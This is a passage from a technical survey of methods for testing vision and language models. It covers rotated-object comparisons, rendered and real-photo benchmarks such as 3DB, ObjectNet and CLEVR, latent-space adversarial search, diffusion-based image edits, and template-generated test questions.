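Alcorn and colleagues left open how many of Inception-v3's failures people would share. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared people with AI models, varying only the object's rotation. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object without a background. For each object, they used an upright view and a rotated view that a network called EfficientNet had recognised. For 45 of the objects, they also used a rotated view that EfficientNet had got wrong.

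Twenty-four people and a range of models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would get 50% right. The wrong name was usually either EfficientNet's mistaken answer or its second choice. Half the people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. In both groups, flickering noise followed the image to interrupt further processing. Everyone later saw the same images again with no time limit and took two seconds on average. The table gives accuracy in percent.

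| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

Rotation made no significant difference to people who had enough time. When people saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers, so an experiment that shows people images only briefly can make a network look more human than it is. Claude 3 Opus could score below 50% because Ollikka and colleagues counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.

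The choice of images put the classifiers at a disadvantage, because EfficientNet had already misclassified nearly half the rotated views. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the rotated views that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on the others, so the views it got wrong were also hard for other networks. People did about equally well on both sets, and were still well ahead of the classifiers on the views EfficientNet had recognised.

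Ollikka and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers failed because the images were rendered. When they turned the objects only 10 degrees from their usual pose, the five classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100%. These renders were as artificial as the ones with larger rotations, so the larger rotations must have caused most of the failures.

Choosing between two names is easier than naming an object unaided. If someone recognises a share k of the objects and guesses the rest, their accuracy is

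k + (1 − k)/2.

The classifiers' score of 67.1% then corresponds to recognising about 34% of the rotated objects, and people's score of 98.9% corresponds to recognising about 98%. The figure for people may still be too high, because seeing "stretcher" among the options can help someone make sense of an odd view. The images also don't include the distant or partly cropped objects in Alcorn and colleagues' random sample, so the results don't show how many of those objects people could name.

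The vision-language models in this comparison date from 2024. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) compares newer models with people, but on judging rotation rather than naming objects. These are different abilities, because a model could name a mug from every side and still be unable to judge how far it had turned. Nine open-source models could usually tell whether an object had rotated (84.2%). When they had to judge a rotation against a threshold of 90 degrees, they averaged 37.1%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people got 93.3%. Commercial models did better but showed the same pattern.

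### Rebuilding rendered scenes with real objects

Building the scene and photographing it is the most direct way to check whether a failure on rendered images recurs with real objects. Leclerc and colleagues did this with 3DB, their software for testing vision models. A user supplies 3D objects and surroundings and chooses which factors to vary, such as pose, background, texture or zoom. A search method then picks combinations, Blender renders them, and the software records the model's outputs.

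The researchers obtained real objects with matching 3D models and made a 3D model of a studio room. They used 3DB to test ResNet-18 in the virtual room, and for each object picked five renders that the model had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. They then placed the real object in the real room. A phone app laid a see-through copy of the render over the camera's view, so that they could match the photograph to the render.

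ResNet-18's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the render 85% of the time. Suppose the renders had said nothing about the photographs, and ResNet-18 got a share p of the photographs right whatever had happened in the render. Half the renders were successes and half were failures, so the expected agreement would be

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

An agreement of 85% is far above this, and it is good evidence that most of the failures were not caused by the renderer.

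Successes and failures could still recur at different rates without changing the overall figure. If every success recurred but only 70% of failures did, agreement would also be 85%, and a developer who tried to fix the failures would waste almost a third of the effort. Leclerc and colleagues therefore report the two rates separately for each object. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, which is consistent with the problem with scanned reflections.

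Results on rendered images were among the more reliable for the bowl, the mug and the sandal. This is surprising, because ResNet-18 rarely recognised the mug or the bowl even in simple poses. The most likely explanation is that these two objects are also hard for ResNet-18 to recognise in real life. Without the photographs, a tester might have attributed the failures to the renderer.

The experiment used one carefully modelled room and one classifier, ResNet-18, which has 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Results on rendered images and real objects might agree less for a scene assembled from free online models. The experiment also doesn't measure how often ResNet-18 fails, because the researchers chose equal numbers of successes and failures.

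### Varying real photographs

Testers can also have people vary real scenes instead of rendering them. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to photograph objects in their own homes. The researchers randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The workers' phones showed the rotation as a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and workers turned the object to match the box before taking the picture.

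Workers sent in 95,824 images for ObjectNet, and the researchers kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. Many of the rejected images showed a photograph of the object on a screen. Workers could match a requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are hard to balance in odd positions, so pose still depends partly on the kind of object. ObjectNet also doesn't make up for the lack of animals in 3D collections, because the researchers left out living things, along with anything too large, dangerous or hard to move.

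Six classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. Seven people named about 95% of the pictured objects correctly. Not all of the drop was due to pose, background and viewpoint. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the researchers for giving the classifiers whole, cluttered scenes instead of cutting out the object, which tests whether a model can find an object as well as recognise it.

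Barbu and colleagues argue that the three controlled factors explain much of the drop, because accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. But they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if rooms don't matter. A class has about 160 images, or 40 per room. If a classifier's true accuracy were 30% in every room, chance alone would put the best and worst of the four rooms about 15 points apart. For three camera angles, the gap would be about 11 points. The rankings are weak evidence that rooms matter and only somewhat better evidence that camera angles do.

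Scores on ObjectNet have risen a great deal since then, and the 40-to-45-point drop no longer describes the best models. ResNet-152 got 29% in Barbu and colleagues' tests. HyperAI's public ranking, *Image Classification On Objectnet*, puts CoCa first with 82.7%, followed by LiT with 82.5% and BASIC with 82.3%. These three models come from 2021 and 2022, so newer ones may well do better.

The score also depends on how the tester gets an answer from the model. Leinberger (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, tested recent models by finding the ImageNet pictures whose activations were most similar to those of each new picture and taking a weighted vote among their labels. The best model got only 35.0% on ObjectNet with this method. This score can be compared with those of other models in the thesis, but not with CoCa's.

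### When a small gap misleads

Suppose three models score 80%, 81% and 82% on photographs, and 82%, 81% and 80% on renders. Each model's two scores differ by only 1.3 points on average, but a developer who chose by the render scores would pick the model that does worst on photographs. If the models instead scored 60%, 61% and 62% on renders, the average difference would be 20 points, but the developer would pick the model that does best on photographs.

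Leinberger's results show that this can happen in practice. He used Unreal Engine to render two image sets. Multi-Factor varies viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog, while Multi-Color gives objects plain plastic surfaces in different colours. The table compares both sets with ObjectNet. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on that set as on ObjectNet.

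| | Multi-Factor | Multi-Color | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 28 model configurations (%) | 21.4 | 19.0 | 21.8 |
| DINOv3-B (%) | 26.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| CLIP-B, further trained on ImageNet (%) | 25.7 | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Rank correlation with ObjectNet | 0.83 | 0.94 | |

Models average almost the same accuracy on Multi-Factor as on ObjectNet, but Multi-Color better predicts how they rank on ObjectNet, even though its plastic objects look less like real ones. Multi-Factor puts DINOv3-B slightly ahead of CLIP-B, yet DINOv3-B gets fewer than half as many ObjectNet photographs right as CLIP-B.

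Most models kept roughly the same rank, and Leinberger calls DINOv3-B an outlier. It also did badly on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet, scoring 53.8%, compared with 79.2% on ImageNet. Either the model has a weakness that doesn't show up on Multi-Factor, or something went wrong when it was tested on the other sets.

The 3D model of an object can also cause a very low score. On Multi-Factor, the AI models recognised buses only 0.8% of the time on average, and 2.4% when any kind of bus counted as correct. Leinberger attributes low scores on such objects to the AI models' reliance on texture, fine detail and context. An unusual or badly made 3D bus would also lower the scores, and the quickest way to check for this is to ask people what the object is.

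Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports lower scores on 50 photorealistic synthetic scenes than on 50 photographs, but the same ranking of models. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) compares objects hidden by something in the real scene with objects that researchers covered by editing the image. The model rankings were similar but not identical, so edited images are a better guide to large differences between models than to small ones.

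In *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models on two tasks, using drone photographs and synthetic drone images, which came from image generators instead of a renderer. All four models were worse at finding debris on roads in the synthetic images, but the best model stayed the same. For finding vehicles and pedestrians, all four did better on the synthetic images, but the best model changed, and three of the six pairs of models ranked in the opposite order. The vehicle and pedestrian comparison is less certain, because the researchers didn't estimate its sampling error and the two sets of images showed different kinds of scenes.

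### What a rendered test should report

These results suggest six things for testers to publish alongside a score on renders:

1. The model's accuracy on each object in an ordinary pose, next to its accuracy on photographs of similar objects. This is a stricter check than the one good view per object that MAPS requires.
2. People's accuracy on the same renders, how long they had to look, and whether they chose from a list or named the object themselves.
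3. The share of failures that recur when someone rebuilds a random sample of them with real objects, and the same figure for successes. If 85 out of 100 failures recur, the margin of error is about 7 points either way.
4. How well the scores match those on photographs. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) measures both the average difference in scores and the rank correlation, and treats keeping the models in order as the minimum requirement. For each pair of models, Zhi and colleagues count a preference as preserved only if the difference is larger than the sampling error on both sets and points the same way.
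5. Whether the main failures recur in a second renderer, as Meloni and colleagues tested with Unity, or at least with different materials and lighting.
6. Which kinds of object the collection lacks, and which features of real scenes the renders leave out, such as clutter or objects that partly hide one another.

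## Learned generators in place of a 3D model

A renderer needs a numerical description of the scene, but many kinds of input have no such description. There are no meshes for handwritten digits, and no graphics program computes a sentence from a list of parameters. Testers can instead train a neural network on a large collection of examples to produce more like them, or use a network that someone else has trained. This learned generator turns a short list of numbers, called a vector, into an image or a sentence.

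The tester encodes an input as a learned vector u, changes u slightly, uses a learned generator G to decode it into a new input, and gives that input to the model. With a handwritten 5, a small change might thicken one stroke. The vector u differs from z because its numbers come from training and need not correspond to anything in the world.

Three kinds of generator are common. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input into a vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from it. A variational autoencoder also pushes the vectors towards a simple distribution, usually the normal one, so that testers can draw new vectors at random. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated examples from real ones. GANs usually give sharper images than variational autoencoders, but they have no encoder. A diffusion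 model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, usually following a written description.

### Searching for the nearest mistake

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, used GAN-based generators for both images and sentences. They trained a second network, the inverter I, to find the vector for a given input. For an input x and a classifier f, they then looked for

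u* = argmin_u ‖u − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(u)) ≠ f(x),

which is the closest vector whose decoded input gets a different answer. For images, the basic search draws 5,000 random vectors within a distance of 0.01 of I(x), decodes them all and runs the classifier on each. If no answer changes, it draws from the next shell, 0.01 further out, and so on. The search needs only the classifier's answers, so it also works on models without gradients and on commercial services.

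For text, the generator was trained on sentences of up to ten words from a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The classifiers had to decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. The search changed the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog", and one classifier switched its answer from contradiction to implication.

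The table gives the average distance from the original vector to the nearest mistake, for 100 digits and 1,260 sentences.

| Task | Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45 | 1.24 |
| | LeNet | 98.71 | 1.61 |
| Sentence pairs | Average of word vectors | 62.04 | 0.12 |
| | LSTM | 69.60 | 0.14 |
| | TreeLSTM | 89.04 | 0.26 |

More accurate classifiers needed larger moves, and the same pattern held for 80 other digit classifiers. The distances for digits and sentences aren't comparable because they come from different generators.

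Zhao and colleagues also searched the October 2017 version of Google Translate for two-verb English sentences whose German translation had only one verb. They found that the translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

The method assumes that a small move leaves the correct answer unchanged, but some published examples break this assumption. Small moves from a sentence about a man playing an electric guitar on stage produced "A man is playing with an elephant". In another example, the first sentence describes a man walking among large trees, and the search changed the second from "The man is lost in the woods" to "The man is lost in a bed". TreeLSTM's answer changed from "neither" to "contradiction". The new answer is arguably right for the new pair, but the search counts it as a mistake.

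This problem gets worse as classifiers improve, because the search has to move further to change their answers. In a small pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the altered sentences for the LSTM to be similar to the originals, but only 58% of those for TreeLSTM. People also thought 88% of the altered digits for the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those for LeNet. They judged how natural the digits looked and how close they were to the originals, but were not asked which digit they saw. The distances are therefore better evidence for ranking classifiers than for showing that any one answer was wrong.

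The inverter causes a further error, because G(I(x)) is only approximately x. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, avoid it with a normalizing flow, a network that can run exactly backwards. A typical layer splits its input into two halves and computes

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁),

where s and t can be any neural networks. Since y₁ equals x₁, the layer's inverse can compute s and t again and recover x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁)). Yüksel and colleagues used the flow to produce training images rather than tests. For a tester, it guarantees that the search starts from the real input, but not that the label survives the first step away from it.

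### Learning a range of changes from pairs

A tester who cares about one kind of change, such as lighting, can collect pairs of inputs that differ in that way. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, train a variational autoencoder on such pairs. Their generator takes an original x and a vector u, and produces a changed version of x. The set of allowed changes is

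S(x) = { G(u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε },

so a tester can look for the worst case in S(x) in the same way as within a pixel-distance limit.

Wong and Kolter define two properties that a good set S(x) should have. For a real pair, it should contain an image within a small distance δ of the changed image, and the real changed image should have a high probability when u is drawn at random. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough gives both properties. In the first proof, δ falls to zero as the training objective approaches its theoretical limit, which such networks may never reach in practice.

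The first property ensures that S(x) includes real changes, but it doesn't exclude unreal ones, so even the set of all possible images has it. The second property helps exclude them, because a set that spread its probability over all images would give each real one very little probability. But neither property rules out an occasional image in S(x) with a different correct answer.

For lighting, they used photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, so they didn't have to model the lamps, walls or furniture. On scenes not used in training, the closest image in S(x) had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.049 for a random draw, which usually shows different lighting. They then trained networks to label the materials in each picture. Under the worst lighting in the largest set, a network trained with one fixed lamp position labelled 14.9% correctly.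 Training on all the real photographs raised this to 27.1%, and training on worst cases from S(x) to 35.4%.

### Robustness to pixel changes often doesn't carry over

Wong and Kolter also learned a set of 12 image corruptions, including fog and blur, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives accuracy in percent. A radius of 3.9 covers half of the real corruptions, and a radius of 10.2 covers three quarters.

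| Training | Original images | Real corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Against pixel changes (Euclidean norm) | 90.8 | 74.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Against pixel changes (maximum norm) | 89.7 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Against the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training against pixel changes helped a good deal at the smaller radius but much less at the larger one. The network in the last row had an advantage because it trained on the same set that the test uses.

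Corruptions such as blur don't move the objects in an image. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* also tests larger changes, by altering values inside an image generator instead of the generator's input. The main experiment uses BigGAN, a GAN that builds an image layer by layer. Its early layers determine coarse features such as the shape of a building, and its late layers determine fine ones such as the texture of a brick. The researchers added a small change to the output of chosen layers and increased it until the classifier gave a wrong label that they had picked at random.

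Five people voted on every image, before and after the change, to check that its label was correct. In a typical run they rejected 53 of 192 unchanged images, more than a quarter, because BigGAN had failed to produce the intended object.

The table gives the average size of the change that fooled each classifier, so higher numbers mean more robustness. Sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
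|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, trained against pixel changes (Euclidean norm) | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained against pixel changes (maximum norm) | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Training against pixel changes made ResNet50 far more robust to fine changes, but cut its robustness to coarse ones by almost two thirds. The researchers suggest that ordinary classifiers depend mostly on fine texture. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail has to depend on coarse features, and some of those, such as background colour, are unreliable too. On MNIST digits, the same training had no effect on robustness to coarse changes.

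Generators also allow a family of robustness measures that mirror the usual ones for pixels. A tester can measure accuracy on generated images, accuracy after random moves of u, the average distance to the nearest mistake, or the share of images with no mistake within a fixed distance. Random moves need some care. If u has a standard normal distribution, adding noise makes it longer than the vectors the generator learned from, and the images may get worse for that reason alone. Testers can correct this with

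u′ = (u + εn) / √(1 + ε²),

where n is standard normal noise. Each number in u + εn has variance 1 + ε², so each number in u′ has variance 1 again. Researchers applied these measures to 45 small classifiers of digits, faces and scenes. More accurate classifiers withstood larger moves of u, but there was no consistent link with robustness to pixel changes.

### Many coordinate systems fit the same data

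With a renderer, a tester can change the camera distance and know that nothing else has changed. Changing one number in u may change several properties of the image at once, and collecting more images doesn't rule this out.

Suppose a collection of mug pictures varies in only two ways, the size of the mug, a, and how red it is, b. Both are in standard deviations from the average, and they are independent and normally distributed. The density of mugs is then

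p(a, b) = (1/2π) · exp(−(a² + b²)/2).

Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (a + b)/√2, u₂ = (b − a)/√2.

Because u₁² + u₂² = a² + b², the new coordinates have the same density as a and b, so they are also independent and normally distributed. A generator that takes u₁ and u₂, converts them back to size and redness, and draws the mug produces the same pictures with the same frequencies as one that takes a and b directly. The pictures therefore give a training program no basis for choosing between the two generators, however many pictures there are.

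But if a tester raises u₁ by 1 and keeps u₂ fixed, both a and b rise by 0.71, so the mug gets larger and redder. If the model then fails, the tester can't tell whether the change in size or colour caused the failure.

A rotation doesn't change distances, so a test that measures the distance to the nearest mistake gives the same result. But other changes of coordinates preserve the distribution while changing distances. For example, one can turn each point around the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its distance from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (2, 0) are 1 apart before this twist and about 1.68 apart after it, so the nearest mistake can depend on which coordinates happened to result from training. Neither the rotation nor the twist changes the set of all points within a distance ε of the origin, so the worst case over a set like Wong and Kolter's also stays the same.

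The argument holds for any independent continuous factors, not only normally distributed ones, because they can be stretched into normal ones, rotated, and stretched back. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the problem of recovering independent components after nonlinear mixing has many solutions. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that for two or more independent factors, infinitely many generators fit the data equally well while mixing every factor into every coordinate.

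Extra information or assumptions can make the coordinates unique:

- Labels help most directly. If someone records the size and redness of enough mugs, only one choice of axes matches the records.
- Pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor also work. Making a mug larger without changing its colour changes both u₁ and u₂ but only one of a and b. This fixes the axes, except for their order, direction and scale.
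- A simpler generating process can be enough. If the factors mix only linearly and at most one of them is normally distributed, standard methods recover them up to order and scale. Two independent factors with flat distributions fill a square, for instance, and after a 45-degree turn they fill a diamond, in which the coordinates are no longer independent.

The assumptions have to rule out rotations. Those behind the result by Zimmermann and colleagues don't, so size and colour could still mix.

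### Named attributes

Training a generator on labelled images gives the tester named controls. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, used generators trained on labelled photographs of faces, with settings for attributes such as glasses and age. They used gradients to adjust the settings until a classifier that labels faces as male or female changed its output. For example, adding glasses to a woman's face made the classifier label it "male".

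A control named for one attribute may also change others. Joshi and colleagues note that attributes can't be perfectly separated in practice, partly because they occur together in the training photographs. In *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025), an older editing method adds a fringe to a man's face but also adds traces of makeup and makes him look like someone else. If a classifier changed its answer on that picture, a tester might blame the fringe when the makeup was the cause.

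### Editing by text instruction

Diffusion models let testers describe the change they want in an image in ordinary words. In the pattern set by *LANCE* (2023), one model captions a photograph, a language model changes one aspect of the caption, and a diffusion model produces a picture that fits the new caption but otherwise stays close to the original. The tester then measures how much the tested model's accuracy changes. Such edits are now cheap. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), an editing model told to change one object or attribute per picture succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, at a total cost of about 643 yuan.

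Edits still spill over into parts of the picture that should stay the same. *SR-Edit* (2026) measures how similar those parts are before and after the edit, on a scale where 1 means identical. The older editor InstructPix2Pix scored 0.76 and the newer Qwen-Image-Edit 0.87. A correction step raised the scores to 0.86 and 0.94. *CoCoEdit* (2026) reports a conflict between making the requested change well and leaving the rest alone. In *Causal-Adapter* (2025), small changes to the prompt's wording determined whether an edit worked at all.

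Similarity scores treat all unintended changes alike, although a slightly different wall matters less than a missing hat. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) instead has a vision-language model answer yes-or-no questions about the attributes that should stay the same. The error is the average change in the probability of "yes" between the original and the edited picture.

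In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) show how to separate the effect of editing an image from the effect of rebuilding it with a diffusion model. They tested 13 models that assign a class to every pixel, and scored the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The average score was 84.4 on the original photographs and 83.2 after the diffusion model had rebuilt them without any edit, so rebuilding alone lowered the score by about one point. The average was 80.5 after changes to an object's colour, 79.6 after changes to the weather, 76.2 after changes to the style and 60.0 after changes to the material.

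Yin and colleagues limit spillover by restoring the original content outside the object's outline at every step of an object edit. They also filter the results, partly by hand. One automatic filter ignores any pixel where a reference model's loss is more than twice or less than half the average for that class. This removes faulty patches, but it can also remove real failures, so the true drops may be larger than the reported ones.

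### When the edit changes the correct answer

Some errors in a generated test picture, such as a wall of the wrong colour, may do no harm, but a wrong label always does. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) generates new pictures from edited captions instead of editing a photograph. GPT-6 Luna suggests additions to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A diffusion model generates a picture from each new caption, and an object detector discards pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly. The caption whose picture gives a ResNet-50 the highest loss goes into the next round. After three rounds, the dragonfly sits on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny planets.

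Pictures made from the plain captions lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so their artificial look didn't cause the larger drops. With the additions to the captions, four classifiers' average accuracy was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Training classifiers to resist pixel changes again gave no significant protection.

Seven people checked 699 of the pictures. The detector had rejected 99 that contained the labelled object and accepted 79 that didn't, which was about 16% of the pictures it accepted. That share is too small to explain a fall from 77.0% to 24.0%, but it is an average over all three rounds, and the search may favour such pictures because a classifier is likely to have a high loss on a picture labelled "dragonfly" that contains no dragonfly. If five candidates are left in a round and each has a 16% chance of lacking the object, independently of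 the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. To find out how much of the drop is real, people would have to check the pictures from the last round and score the classifiers only on those that contain the labelled object.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) has a stricter check. Its edits remove an essential part of an object, and the tested models have to notice that the part is gone. Three people viewed all 452 originals and their edited versions in mixed order, without knowing which were which. If at least two disagreed with the intended answer or saw obvious traces of editing, the item was edited again. This happened to 21 items (4.6%). In the final set, people gave the intended answer 97.6% of the time for edited pictures and every time for originals.

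Edits that make something look unusual are harder. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses an image model to give animals the wrong number of legs and road signs the wrong shape. The researchers had to reject some of the results, which they say fits a tendency of image models to fall back on familiar forms. Without this check, a tester could mark a model wrong for correctly counting four legs. The researchers also ran unedited pictures through the same image model, so that the edited ones wouldn't stand out by their look.

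Some testers automate the check. In an example from *DreamRealm* (2026), the question is how large a red block is, and the editor enlarges the block so that the correct answer changes from "small" to "large". Gemini 2.5 Pro then rates the edit and answers the question from the new picture alone. This is much cheaper than asking people, but if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the model under test, it can approve a picture with the wrong label or reject a good one.

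## Generating test questions from a known structure

An image editor can change the correct answer without the tester noticing. With text, testers can reduce this risk by choosing a formal structure z, computing the answer y(z) with a program, and then generating the text x. This is the closest equivalent to a renderer for language, because the tester knows the structure and the answer before the text exists.

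### A word problem, step by step

Suppose a tester wants many versions of a problem about sharing fruit.

1. They choose the variables: a name, a fruit, the number picked in the morning (a), the number picked in the afternoon (b) and the number of friends (k).
2. They set constraints. For example, a and b run from 5 to 20, k runs from 2 to 6, and k must divide a + b so that the answer is a whole number.
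3. They write the answer program, (a + b) / k.
4. They write one or more sentence templates with gaps for the variables.
5. Software draws values, discards any that break a constraint, fills the gaps and runs the program.

| Values | Finished text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mara, apples, 14, 10, 4 | Mara picks 14 apples in the morning and 10 in the afternoon, then shares them equally among 4 friends. How many does each friend get? | 6 |
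| Tom, pears, 9, 12, 3 | Tom picks 9 pears in the morning and 12 in the afternoon, then shares them equally among 3 friends. How many does each friend get? | 7 |
| Mara, apples, 14, 10, 4 | Mara picked 14 apples this morning and 10 this afternoon. If 4 friends share them all equally, how many apples does each one get? | 6 |

The program's arithmetic is exact, but the template can be wrong. If the tester writes "shares them equally with 4 friends", this can be read to mean that Mara keeps a share herself, which makes the answer 24/5 instead of 6. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates and read ten questions generated from each one to catch such errors. They also rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

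### Logical forms, graphs and programs

The program (a + b) / k records nothing about Mara or her apples. Other structures keep more of what the sentence says.

A logical form expresses a meaning as statements about things and events. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, pair the sentence "A cat smiled" with

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁).

In words, x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and x₁ is its agent, the one who does it. The theme is the thing the event happens to. "The girl broke the window" and "The window was broken by the girl" have the same agent and theme, although their word order differs. In "The lake froze", the lake is the subject of the sentence but the theme of the event.

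A graph of who did what to whom shows these roles as labelled arrows, here from "break" to "girl" and from "break" to "window". It doesn't need variable names such as x₁. COGS numbers each variable by the position of a word in the sentence, counting from 0, so the burning is x₂ in "The cake burned" but x₅ in "The cake on the table burned". A model that has to write out logical forms might understand the second sentence and still get the numbering wrong. *ReCOGS* (2023) finds that incidental details of how COGS writes its logical forms strongly affect models' scores.

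An executable program gives the steps for finding an answer. For "How many red things are there?", it might be

count(filter_color(red, scene())),

which takes all the objects in a scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. It needs data to run on, such as a list of objects or a database.

Each structure leaves something out. The program (a + b) / k would be the same if Mara were sorting coins into jars. A simple graph of roles can't show whether "Every girl broke a window" means one window or several, while a full logical form can. Neither the graph nor the logical form normally records emphasis, so "It was the girl who broke the window" gets the same roles as the plain sentence. None of the three records tone or politeness, so "Book me a taxi" and "Could you possibly get me a taxi?" lead to the same booking program. The three structures also omit the speaker's purpose, such as catching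 a flight, which can determine whether a later taxi would do. A tester can add a setting for politeness and treat it as a nuisance factor, but then someone has to write templates for each level of politeness.

### CLEVR: a known scene and a known question

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) generates both the image and the question from known structures. Each scene has three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A scene graph lists every object with its properties and its position relative to the others. Software renders the scene in Blender. To make a question, it chooses one of 90 question families and fills in the family's program and one of its text templates. It then runs the program on the scene graph to get the answer. The collection has 100,000 images and 853,554 different questions.

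Randomly filled templates often produce bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if there are two such cubes. If the scene contains only one cube, a model can answer without finding the sphere. Johnson and colleagues' software searches for template values that avoid both problems. Such errors can be common. A check against the scene graphs flagged 138 of the 600 template questions about CLEVR scenes in *VLM-UQBench* (2026), including 94 of the 150 about spatial relations, mostly because a description fitted more than one object.

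Knowing a question's program also lets researchers find shortcuts to the answer. Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each program as long as the answer stayed the same. In a scene where every cube is brown, for instance, a model can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. Models' error rates rose with the length of the shortened program but not with the length of the full program.

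The best of the 2016 models, which could focus on parts of the image, still relied on familiar combinations of shape and colour. Johnson and colleagues trained it on scenes in which cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four. When the two shapes swapped colours, its accuracy at naming their colours fell from 85% to 51%. On questions about whether two objects had the same colour, size, shape or material, no model beat the 50% expected from guessing.

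These results are now outdated. *DDRprog* (2018) reports that new network designs quickly solved CLEVR, with or without access to the programs. Researchers still use CLEVR's software. *CVT-Bench* (2026), for example, generates CLEVR scenes and asks how the objects would be arranged from a different viewpoint, then repeats the test on 100 real indoor scenes.

Current models have trouble with some generated puzzles. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested two models on 300 images for each of three tasks and gave 60 items to 30 people. The table shows accuracy in percent.

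| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the opposite face of a cube from its unfolded net | 59.3 | 53.3 | 80.8 |
| Count the cubes in a partly hidden tower | 33.3 | 18.7 | 68.8 |
| Count the connected regions in a grid | 28.3 | 7.3 | 64.3 |

Every answer was in the required format, so formatting errors don't explain the low scores. People also made many mistakes, which suggests that the puzzles require careful looking as well as reasoning.

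### New combinations of familiar words

A known structure also lets testers control which combinations appear in a model's training data. Someone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can understand "jump twice" without having heard it before. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation.

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) wrote a small grammar for the SCAN test. The grammar combines 13 words into 20,910 commands, and a set of rules turns each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "walk left and jump twice" becomes LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, on some commands and tested them on others.

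| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8 |
| Those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| All combinations with "turn left", which training showed only by itself | 90.3 |
| All combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1.2 |

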